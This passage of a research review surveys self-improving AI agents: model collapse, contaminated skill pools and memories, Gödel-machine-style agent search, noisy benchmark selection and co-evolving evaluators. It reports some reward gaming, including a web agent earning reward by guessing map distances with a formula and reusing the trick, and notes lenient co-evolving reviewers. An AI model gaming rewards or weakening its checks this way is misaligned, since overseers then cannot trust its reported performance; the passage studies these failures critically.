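An agent's counterpart to a copying error is a harmful change that later versions inherit, such as a skill with a faulty step, a wrong memory, or an edit that breaks a tool. The analogy with Eigen's molecules is loose because software copies files exactly, so errors enter only when the loop changes something. The loop can test each change before keeping it and restore an old version from a backup. If it does both reliably, the agent has no error threshold in Eigen's sense, because its best version can't disappear.

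An agent can also repeat an old mistake in a new skill, because it often reads its old skills while writing the new one. Eigen's formula leaves this out because it assumes that copying errors are independent.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built language models that make copying errors. Each model writes a 1,791-character program that trains the next model to write the same program. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring programs were exact copies, and the other 17 were broken. By Eigen's criterion, a line with this rate of exact copying needs more than about 1.4 offspring per model to survive. Hintze also added comments to the program, which don't affect how it runs. One model with a misspelling in a comment passed it to all 20 of its offspring.

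Selection tends to reduce copying errors, and Hintze points out that a language model, unlike an organism, could eliminate them. It would then stop evolving, because copying errors are also its source of variation. A self-evolving agent avoids this problem by copying exactly and making its changes separately.

### Model collapse

A loop that trains each model on its predecessor's output copies inexactly, because the new model learns from a finite sample. The effect appears even with a normal distribution. Draw $n$ numbers from one, calculate their mean and variance, draw $n$ new numbers from the normal distribution with those values, and repeat. Numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the calculated variance is too small by an average factor of $(n-1)/n$. After $t$ generations,

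$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac1n\right)^t \sigma^2.$$

With $n = 100$, the average variance falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations and to 0.7% after 500. A typical run narrows about twice as fast, because a few runs that stay wide raise the average. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the average, but a typical run still narrows. Each run's mean also drifts, and the run ends as a narrow peak about one standard deviation from the true mean.

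This is the simplest form of model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two other sources of error in real models besides sampling. The model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit.

Shumailov and others brought model collapse to wide attention in 2024, using loops that replace the old data in each generation. Gerstgrasser and others replied in the same year that the error stays bounded if the loop keeps the original data and adds the synthetic data to it. *Context Collapse* (2026) confirms for linear regression that replacing the data makes the error grow without limit and that keeping it almost surely prevents this. However, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that keeping the data is enough only under certain regularity conditions.

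Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, show for normal distributions that bounded error is a weaker goal than finding the truth. If the loop starts with 100 real data points and never discards anything, the expected variance stays above 98% of the true value, however much synthetic data follows. But without new real data, the estimates never converge to the true values, because the errors of the original sample remain. They converge exactly when

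$$\sum_t (\text{real share of batch } t) \times (\text{batch } t\text{'s share of all data so far}) = \infty.$$

If all batches are the same size, the second factor shrinks like $1/t$, so any fixed share of real data is enough, even 1%. A share that falls like $1/\ln t$ is also enough, but one that falls like $1/\sqrt t$ is not.

Convergence can still be very slow. Turgeman and Tirer find that the mean converges at the best possible rate when less than half of each batch is synthetic, and more slowly beyond that. Their update rule implies that the squared error shrinks like $t^{-2(1-\alpha)}$ when the synthetic share $\alpha$ is above one half. With 90% synthetic data, halving the squared error takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many when all the data is real.

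The dispute is therefore partly about what "collapse" means. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Schaeffer and others that counted eight definitions. It examines which parts of language disappear first, and compares the process to a language passing between generations of speakers, where each learner smooths out some irregularities.

Guo and colleagues had each of ten generations of a model write 50,000 passages and trained a fresh copy of the original model on each set, so errors could pass between generations only through the text. Rare forms disappeared first. The models replaced "wrung" with "wringed" by the third generation, while the more common "went" mostly survived all ten. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

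One study of LLaMA-2-7B measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in the first three generations, then fell to 0.31. When the researchers kept only the 70% of passages that a larger model rated best on tasks such as question answering, the score ended at 0.48. When they kept a random 70%, it ended at 0.33, hardly better than with no filter. The odds rule for evaluators predicts this result, since a random filter accepts good and bad passages at the same rate. Filtering by rating slowed the loss of irregular verbs but didn't stop it, and they fell by 15% instead of 43%.

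Guo and colleagues argue that the early rise comes from learners simplifying the language rather than from training cleaning up messy text. As a control, they started from artificially regular text, and the measure still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, so cleaning up could explain much of the original rise. The study used two fairly old models with 7 billion weights. Every generation replaced the data, so the study doesn't test whether keeping the original text would have prevented the decline.

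### Contaminated skill pools

When the model's weights stay frozen, errors can still build up in its notes. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, studied agents that write short instructions, called skills, after each round of tasks and read them in later rounds. If $M_r$ is the pool after round $r$ and $S_r$ is the set of new skills, then

$$M_r = M_{r-1} \cup G(S_r), \qquad S_r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid M_{r-1}),$$

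where $\pi$ is the process that writes skills and $G$ decides which ones to admit. Since the agent writes new skills with the old pool in view, a faulty skill can pass its mistake on.

Two agents ran for five rounds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, with three attempts per task. One agent admitted every skill. The other admitted a skill only if it had the right format, did no harm on 14 separate tasks, passed a review by a language model, and improved results in combination with the other admitted skills. An agent with only three handwritten skills solved 46% of the tasks.

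| Round | Skills, all admitted | Tasks solved | Skills, tested first | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Shang and colleagues define the critical size for what they call a phase transition as whichever size gave the best score, in this case 105 skills. Any curve that rises and then falls has such a size, and their model doesn't predict where it lies. Eigen's threshold is a balance between selection and error, but the agent that admits everything doesn't select among its skills.

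Deleting the eight skills identified as harmful recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points of performance lost since the peak. Deleting their descendants as well recovered 6.7 points, but this required a record of which skills the agent had read when it wrote each new one, and ordinary systems don't keep such a record. In one case, the agent had derived two other skills from a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a file. Those two stayed in the pool after the faulty skill was removed, and the agent kept failing four of seven related tasks.

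The researchers conclude that the damage is irreversible, but the only repair they tested was deletion. The model's weights never changed, so restoring a saved copy of the round-three pool should bring the agent back to about 62%. The agent would lose any useful skills from later rounds, but Eigen's molecules have no comparable way to recover.

Inherited mistakes may not have caused the whole decline, because having 179 skills to read may distract the agent even if each one is sound. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and the number of skills might account for some of the loss that remained after the descendants were gone. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes capping the number of skills and retiring old ones, which would help in either case.

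The harm also depended on the tasks. On 200 shorter tasks from another benchmark, the agent solved 57.5% with the three handwritten skills, 65.5% with all 179 skills, and 69% with the tested pool. On 25 new Terminal-Bench tasks, the tested pool raised the score from 32% to 44%, a difference of three tasks.

### Wrong lessons in memory

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes another way for a mistake to survive deletion. An agent follows a wrong rule and stores a record of what it did. Even after someone deletes the rule, the agent can infer it again from the record. Ordinary mishaps can start this process. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) describes how an agent may turn a single noisy episode into a lasting skill.

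Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of memory on three benchmarks with three models. Averaged over the nine combinations, agents solved 41% of new tasks without memory, 49% with only inferred rules, 53.5% with only raw records, and 49% with both. The best method, at 60%, stored the records, wrote fresh advice for each task when it seemed useful, and discarded the advice afterwards. These results suggest that keeping records works better than keeping rules, but they don't show that wrong rules regenerated. Rules and records shared limited space in the agent's context, so rules may have lowered scores by displacing records. The direct evidence for regeneration is a correlation between earlier rules and later ones.

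*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how a bad lesson spreads. One task for its web-browsing agents was to find travel distances on an online map. When the map failed to load, an agent sometimes estimated the distance from coordinates with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the Earth's surface. Some of these estimates earned a reward, so the trick entered the agent's memory. The earlier this happened, the more often the agent used the trick in later tasks.

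Because such accidents persist, agents that start out identical can come to perform differently. Ye and colleagues ran two memory systems, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, three times each on 12 groups of tasks, using GPT-5-mini. In 17 of 24 cases, the standard deviation between runs was higher than for the same agent without memory. On tasks involving the programming site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, and the pattern was weaker with other models. ReasoningBank increased the spread in 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

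The benefit of memory also depended on the order of the tasks. WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web-browsing tasks, starts with easier ones. In this order, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher than the agent without memory, a difference that chance could explain ($p = 0.23$, or 0.07 with six runs). In two shuffled orders, it scored an average of 4.5 points lower. Giving the agent better feedback when it wrote its memories recovered some of the loss, but the agent without memory still did better. Order mattered less on a visual version of the benchmark, where ReasoningBank did slightly better than no memory in every order.

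Part of the benefit in earlier studies may have come from weak starting agents. The original ReasoningBank paper reported that memory raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks. Ye and colleagues' agent, which used a newer model and better software, solved 55.3% of the same tasks without memory. When they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in their own setup on all 812 tasks, memory raised its success rate by 2 points with the tasks in their original order and lowered it by 1 point with the tasks shuffled.

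Variation between runs also weakens the evidence for a threshold in skill pools. On a group of 48 WebArena tasks, three identical runs of ReasoningBank differed by as much as 10.4 points, close to the 12.3-point fall that Shang and colleagues saw on 50 tasks. They attempted each task three times, which reduces the noise in a given pool's score but not the chance differences in which skills the agent wrote. They report only one sequence of rounds for each agent, and only several repeats of the whole process would show whether performance regularly peaks and falls.

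## Keeping many lineages and improving the improver

A loop that keeps only its latest version has to build on whatever mistakes that version contains. If it also keeps an archive of older versions, it can branch off from any of them and develop several lineages. The best-known system of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also aimed for its agents to become better at improving themselves as they became better at coding.

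### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The tree starts with one simple agent: a frozen model, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round has four steps.

1. **Choose a parent.** An agent with score $\alpha$ and $n$ working children gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets 0.10. One that scores only 0.3 but has no children gets 0.12, so the loop is slightly more likely to pick it.

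2. **Edit.** A separate model reads the log of one of the parent's failures and proposes a general improvement. The parent then writes this improvement into its own code.

3. **Test in stages.** The child first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On the SWE-bench benchmark, a child that solves over 40% of these and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to another 140.

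4. **Archive.** Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, whatever its score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran three reduced versions:

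| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last version removes both the archive and selection by score, because it builds on the latest working agent whether that agent is good or bad. He's simulation, described earlier, reproduced its poor result from that rule alone. The version that always builds on the best scorer is a fairer test of whether weak parents help, because it still selects by score. The full system beat it by 10 points on SWE-bench and by four tasks out of 50 on Polyglot. However, the researchers report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so we don't know how much the reduced versions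 vary from run to run.

Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their descendants went on to beat every earlier agent in the line. This can happen when a change helps only after a second one. A new editing tool might confuse an agent until a later edit adds instructions for using it, and a loop that always returns to the best scorer never makes that later edit. Similarly, in Ran and colleagues' kernel experiments, the expert's approach usually started out slower than the current best. A low score can also result from bad luck on a small set of tasks.

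### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The DGM rates a parent by its own score, although the goal is to produce good offspring. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which Wang and others introduced in 2025, instead rates a parent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. Clade metaproductivity measures an agent's potential for improvement by what its clade achieves. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), HGM estimates it as the share of tasks solved, $S/(S+F)$, where $S$ and $F$ are the total numbers of tasks that all members of the clade have solved and failed.

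Suppose the first agent has two children, A and B, each child has two children of its own, and every agent attempts 20 tasks:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Own score | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 60% | 24/60 = 40% |
| A's two children | 6 each | 30% | 30% |
| B | 7 | 35% | 29/60 = 48% |
| B's two children | 11 each | 55% | 55% |

A has the highest score in the tree but the worst descendants. Under the DGM's formula, A is four times as likely as B to become a parent again. HGM favours B. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(\kappa(1+S),\,\kappa(1+F))$ and expands the agent with the highest draw. This distribution is centred near the clade score and narrows as results accumulate, so an agent whose clade has few results is still expanded occasionally. With $\kappa = 1$, B's draw is higher than A's about four times in five.

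The two rules differ less in practice than this example suggests. The DGM also finds the better family here, because B's children have high scores and no offspring, so each gets more weight than A. A weakness of the clade score is that it is an average, so a family with one excellent agent and many poor ones gets a low score, even though the loop needs only one excellent agent at the end.

Wang and others link the measure to Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. His account of the design, *Goedel Machines*, shows that any rewrite the machine proves useful is globally optimal, within the limits of what can be proved. The HGM theorem states that, under simplifying assumptions, access to every agent's true clade metaproductivity is enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's choices. Someone who knew what each agent's descendants would achieve would not need a proof. But the true value is unavailable,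 so HGM estimates it from a few existing descendants, and the theorem gives no guarantee for choices based on estimates. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) accordingly describes HGM as an approximation to the ideal.

HGM also reduces testing. The DGM gives every working agent the same first 60 SWE-bench tasks, whereas HGM assigns tasks one at a time, mostly to promising agents. It creates a new agent only when $N^{a}$ is at least the number of existing agents, where $N$ is the number of task attempts so far and $a$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $a = 0.6$, 200 attempts allow about 24 agents. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) lists results for both systems on the full Polyglot benchmark with the same model. From a starting score of 20.0%, the DGM reached 27.1% and HGM reached 30.5%.

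### Comparing and crossing lineages

In both systems, each edit starts from a single failure, and He found no detectable sign that the DGM's edits addressed the failure that prompted them. Two later systems base their edits on more information. Group-Evolving Agents, by Weng and others (2026), performs self-improvement within a group of agents from different branches, so that one branch can use what another has learned. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) keeps HGM's search and adds two kinds of edit. For the first, it compares the agent's behaviour on two tasks, at least one of which the agent failed. For the second, it compares two agents from different lineages on the same task, ideally one that failed and one that succeeded, and the failing agent adapts the other's successful approach to its own code.

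Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model. An agent has a list of features, each either right or wrong, and solves a task only if all the features the task needs are right. Suppose a failed task needs features 1 to 5 and only feature 4 is wrong. An editor that sees only this failure has a 1 in 5 chance of picking the faulty feature. If the agent also fails a task that needs features 4 to 8, the two tasks share only features 4 and 5, and the chance rises to 1 in 2. Liu and colleagues prove that both kinds of comparison raise the chance of a repair, provided the comparisons are "sound".

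The benefit of comparison depends largely on this condition. If the first task failed because of feature 1 and the second because of feature 7, the shared features are both fine and the comparison leads the editor away from the faults. The paper's simulation doesn't test how often this happens, because the advantage of comparison is one of its inputs. MGM performs like HGM when that advantage is set to zero and outperforms it at larger values.

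Both systems started from the same agent, used the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and had 200 task attempts. On SWE-bench, HGM raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3% and MGM raised it to 78.3%, a difference of three tasks out of 60. On Polyglot, HGM raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9% and MGM raised it to 93.2%. MGM's Polyglot score was 79.7% without the two-task comparison and 74.6% without the crossing of lineages. The version without crossing scored lower than HGM, although it could do everything HGM does and also had the two-task comparison. Differences of a few points between single runs therefore mean little here, but the 15-point gap on Polyglot is harder to attribute to chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that high costs limited the number of independent runs.

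### Whether the improver improves

An agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing improved agents. In the Price equation, a better improver would raise the second term, the average change from parent to child. The main evidence that the DGM's agents become better improvers comes from a version in which the first agent makes every edit. That version finished about 10 points lower on both benchmarks. Only 32.5% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system, so the later agents seem to be more reliable editors. It is less clear that they have better ideas, since in He's simulation selection alone was enough to produce the DGM's rise.

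The DGM's agents also can't change the procedure that turns a failure into a proposal. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this procedure editable. A hyperagent is one program with two parts: a task agent that does the tasks and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. The choice of parents and the scoring stay fixed. (The Red Queen Gödel Machine, another descendant of the DGM, evolves a reviewer together with the agents.)

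The researchers ran each method five times. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the DGM had. Letting the meta agent change helped in two other fields, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. When the first meta agent made every edit, the median test score was 0% on paper review and 0.21 on the robot task. When the meta agent could change, the scores were 71% and 0.37. Part of the paper-review gain is trivial, because the starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. A DGM whose proposal procedure the researchers had adapted by hand reached 59% and 0.35, which was not significantly worse than the hyperagents' scores.

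A transfer experiment separated the two parts. The researchers gave hyperagents that had evolved on papers and robots a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each hyperagent had 50 rounds to produce a better grader, with its meta agent frozen. The table shows the gain in test accuracy from the starting grader to the best one.

| Parts transferred | Median gain | 95% interval |
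|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 points | 0 to 13 |
| Task agent only | 10 points | 0 to 56 |
| Meta agent only | 62 points | 55 to 66 |
| Both | 63 points | 54 to 63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, which is good evidence that evolution had improved the improver. The evolved meta agents had begun to track scores across generations and keep notes on what had worked, both of which are useful in any field. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM produced no gain in the same test.

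The original meta agent was a weak baseline, however, because in 50 rounds it typically failed to produce a grader that scored above zero. When everything stayed editable for 200 rounds, earlier experience gave hyperagents a faster start, but they finished at 64% compared with 61% for new ones, a difference that was not significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. That would require each improved improver to produce a still better one. One could test this by taking meta agents from several points in a long run, giving each the same 50 rounds on a new task, and checking whether the later ones achieve more.

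Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, compared a fixed and an editable improvement strategy on text-based games, using one frozen model throughout. On the kinds of task used during evolution, the editable strategy did better by 4 to 19 points on all four games where the model made real progress. The advantage almost disappeared on three families of unseen puzzles from another game, where the editable strategy scored 0.98, 1.00 and 0.36 and the fixed one scored 1.00, 0.96 and 0.34. Scores on the first two families were too high to show much difference, but this does not explain the small gap on the third.

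### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

If an evolved scaffold still helps with a different model or benchmark, its changes are more than tricks for passing one test. The results are mixed:

| System | Evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| DGM | SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
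| DGM | SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| DGM | Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| DGM | Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| HGM | Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| MGM | Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| HGM | SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| MGM | SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |

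Scaffolds evolved on SWE-bench transferred well to other models. This fits the changes the DGM made there, such as letting the agent edit part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, or make several attempts and choose the best. Any model can use these changes, though its weights still limit how well it can perform. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, which scored 30.7% on the full benchmark.

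The scaffold evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only about one point each. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count this as generalisation, but one point on 225 tasks is two or three tasks. Both Claude models already scored above 30% with the first agent, while o3-mini scored 14.2%. Evolution may mostly have fixed problems that o3-mini, but not the Claude models, had with the original tools.

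### The best of many noisy scores

The result given for every system here is the score of the best agent out of dozens, which is partly luck. Suppose 30 agents each attempt 50 tasks, and all have a 28% chance of solving any task. Their scores would have a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The highest of 30 scores is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the best agent would score about 41%. This would look like a gain of 13 points, even though no agent is better than any other. With 200 tasks each, the apparent gain would still be about 6 points.

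Giving every agent the same tasks reduces this effect, because agents tend to consistently solve the easy ones and fail the hard ones. Fu and colleagues criticise HGM for drawing tasks at random, since an agent that gets easy tasks looks better than it is. Their system, SIFT, uses a fixed set of tasks and has a language model compare the agents' code in pairs before the slow tests finish.

Comparing scores on the search tasks with scores on a larger test shows how much of a gain survives:

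| Run | Gain on search tasks | Gain on larger test |
|---|---|---|
| DGM, Polyglot | 24.0 points | 16.5 points |
| Hyperagents, Polyglot (median of five runs) | 20.0 points | 18.3 points |
| SIFT, Polyglot | 22 points | 11.1 points |
| SIFT's top scorer, Terminal-Bench | 10 points | −1.1 points |

Besides luck, the shrinkage could come from agents adapting to the particular tasks used in the search. The larger tests include those tasks, so the gains on entirely new tasks are probably even smaller. Leaving the DGM's 50 search tasks out of the full benchmark would lower its best score from 30.7% to roughly 29%. Its three repeat runs on Polyglot don't correct for this, because each reports the agent that did best on the search tasks and so has the same bias.

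In the Terminal-Bench experiment, the starting agent solved 14 of the 50 search tasks and the top scorer solved 19. Fu and colleagues then ran both agents three times on all 89 tasks. The starting agent solved 26.0 on average and the top scorer 25.0. The top scorer from a separate search without the code-reading judge also solved 19 of 50, then averaged 26.0 on the full set. The agent that the judge ranked first had solved only 18 in the search but averaged 32.7. The judge never sees test results, so it can't favour an agent for a lucky score. It found that the top scorer's main new feature, a checking step, was switched off by default. Each setting had only one search, so the judge's success may not repeat, but both top scorers lost their gains on the full set, as expected when agents are selected on noisy scores.

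The papers differ in how much they use held-out tasks. Hyperagents has separate test tasks in every field, and Zhou set some aside for one game. On the hardest of that game's three puzzle families, the best score fell from 0.56 on the development tasks to 0.36 on the test tasks. MGM's main comparison with HGM uses the same small sets of tasks as the search, but its evolved agent also solved 93.3% of the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the search had not used. The DGM's 50% on SWE-bench was measured on the same tasks used to select the agent, and the model that proposed the edits could read the benchmark's private tests for the failures it analysed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues looked for hard-coded answers and found none. The DGM agent's success on Polyglot is better evidence of a real improvement, because neither the search nor the choice of the best agent had used any Polyglot tasks.

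## Letting tasks and evaluators change with the agent

A fixed test does little to guide selection once nearly every variant passes or fails it. If a share $p$ of the variants passes, the variance of the pass/fail score is $p(1-p)$, and the chance that one of two randomly chosen variants passes while the other fails is twice that. A loop therefore needs two unrelated tests on average to tell two variants apart at $p = 0.5$, and about 25 at $p = 0.98$. At $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ the variance is zero, and so is the selection term in the Price equation. A loop can restore differences in scores by changing the tests as the agents change.

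### Arms races in nature and software

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, within a group of related species, extinction is about equally likely however long a species has existed. This seems odd if species adapt over time. His explanation, the Red Queen hypothesis, is that a species' competitors, predators and parasites adapt too, so it has to keep changing to hold its position. The name comes from the queen in *Through the Looking-Glass* who runs to stay in the same place. Biologists soon disputed the constant extinction rate, and a rival account gives more weight to climate and geology over long periods (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*).

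Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, built such an arms race into a search for sorting networks. A sorting network puts numbers in order through a fixed sequence of comparisons, and fewer comparisons are better. The best known network for 16 numbers used 60 comparisons. Hillis first scored a population of 65,536 networks on random test cases. After a few generations, almost every viable network passed most of the tests, and the search got stuck at 65 comparisons.

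He then evolved the tests as well. Each member of a second population held 10 to 20 test cases, and its score was the number that the network at the same grid location failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, tests that exposed it spread, which kept the population from settling on one imperfect design. The best network now used 61 comparisons. Part of the gain may come from longer runs, because the evolved tests were informative enough that each generation needed fewer.

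Co-evolution doesn't guarantee improvement, however. Both sides can cycle without making progress, every contest can become one-sided, or a steady score can hide a decline. The clearest gains come from experiments that guarded against these failures by keeping old opponents, holding the difficulty within the agents' range, or checking results against a standard outside the loop.

### Cycling

Suppose a loop keeps one champion and replaces it with any program that beats it. In rock-paper-scissors, a loop that starts with rock moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each new champion beats the previous one, but against a panel of all three strategies, every champion wins once, draws once and loses once, so by that measure nothing improves. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, also distinguish between a player's perceived performance and its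 performance on an external measure.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured cycling in Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share one computer's memory and try to crash each other. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini rewrites warriors to find the one that does best against the champions of earlier rounds. The search keeps an archive of the best warrior for each type of behaviour, and it performed worse without this diversity.

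Evolving against a single fixed human-written warrior produced specialists. The average specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of 294 human-written warriors, although for 96.3% of them, at least one specialist won or tied. When the opponents changed from round to round, champions became more general. Across 96 runs, they beat or tied a larger share of unseen human-written warriors as the number of rounds increased. Each round started from all the earlier champions, so later champions also benefited from more search, which may explain part of the improvement.

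Kumar and colleagues counted the trios in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Testing against up to ten past champions instead of only the latest reduced these cycles by 77%. But champions became more general even when testing used only the latest one, so in this game cycling at most slowed progress.

Champions from different runs also came to perform more alike against human-written warriors, while their code stayed as varied as before. The researchers compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar traits. The trend is weak and appears only in averages over many runs. Behaviour also changed less and less within each run, partly because of the setup, in which the tenth champion is only one opponent among ten. Keeping many past opponents reduces cycling but also makes the test change more slowly.

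### Tests that are too hard or too easy

If one side becomes much stronger than the other, every contest ends the same way and selection stops, which is called disengagement. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, note that a nearly optimal population is then likely to get worse, because mutations continue but selection no longer removes the harmful ones. Their remedy, reduced virulence, gives less credit to tests that defeat almost every opponent. It reduced disengagement in a simple bit-counting problem, and *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) reports signs that it also helps with sorting networks.

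*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) controls the difficulty in another way. It evolves obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and pairs each course with an agent that trains on it. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) describes the procedure. A course can produce mutated copies only after its agent has reached a minimum score, so new courses start from ones that some agent can already handle. At intervals, the algorithm tries every agent on every course and replaces a course's agent with a copy of another if the other performs better. POET's agents solved many courses that neither direct training nor a control method could solve. The control method built a direct path of increasingly hard courses towards the target course.

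Language models can also set problems for each other or for themselves. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) cites R-Zero, Absolute Zero and SPICE as systems that train on increasingly hard problems they generate themselves. The variance formula suggests aiming for problems that the solver gets right half the time. But an ambiguous problem, or one with a wrong answer key, can also split the solver's answers evenly, so the right difficulty doesn't guarantee that a problem is worth learning from.

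Iacob and colleagues tested a simpler curriculum on a schedule they set in advance. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and partway through the search the researchers put obstacles in the robot's path. The final test was to write rewards for jumping, a task the search had never used. All five searches with the curriculum produced a jumping robot, as did three of the five without it. The mean score was 0.365 with the curriculum and 0.306 without it. With so few searches, chance could explain the difference.

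### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

When the evaluator changes along with the agent, the same score can mean different things at different times. If a paper writer and a paper reviewer evolve together and the reviewer always accepts half the papers, that acceptance rate can't show whether both are improving or both could be drifting towards the same poor standards. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) therefore checks its evaluators against fixed data with known answers, called an anchor.

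It searches in the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but each entry in its archive contains several agents, such as a writer and a reviewer, plus a meta-agent that edits them all. The search runs in epochs. Within each epoch, one frozen reviewer judges every writer's papers, so the scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search tests newly evolved reviewers on the anchor, a set of human-written papers with known accept or reject decisions. The reviewer with the best anchor score at the end of the epoch judges the next epoch's papers.

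For a reviewer with $S$ right and $F$ wrong decisions, this score is the 5th percentile of $\mathrm{Beta}(1+S, 1+F)$, which allows for luck. A challenger with 9 right out of 10 scores about 0.64, so it can't replace a reviewer with 80 right out of 100, which scores about 0.73.

After replacing a reviewer, the loop deletes every score that depended on the old one and rescores an earlier agent only if the search returns to it. In runs that kept the old scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed after the reviewer was replaced. Each epoch is about twice as long as the one before, which limits total rescoring to twice the evaluation budget.

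The anchor contains no machine-written papers, so a reviewer can do well on it and still be too lenient towards the evolved writers. To counter this, the loop collects the papers that the old reviewer accepted and gives later reviewers credit for rejecting them, which counts for a quarter of their score.

### Results on code, papers and proofs

The baseline, HGM-H, uses the same kind of search with frozen evaluators. The table compares the two on held-out tasks.

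| Task | Measure | RQGM | HGM-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | 166 programming tasks solved | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| DeepSWE | 28 programming tasks solved | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Writing papers | Acceptance by four AI reviewers | 38.8% | 21.8% |
| Writing proofs, equal search cost | Average mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Writing proofs, longer search | Average mark out of 7 | 4.33 | 3.73 |

RQGM's lead in programming is three tasks on Polyglot and two on DeepSWE, from a single search per method. Both methods ran the benchmarks' own tests, and RQGM added an evolving code reviewer. This reviewer can't explain much of the lead on DeepSWE, because every version except the last accepted more than 80% of the failing patches it saw, and the last took over only after the search had produced its best coder. Another possible explanation is that work on either the coder or the reviewer helped the other, since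 83% of the accepted code edits changed code they share.

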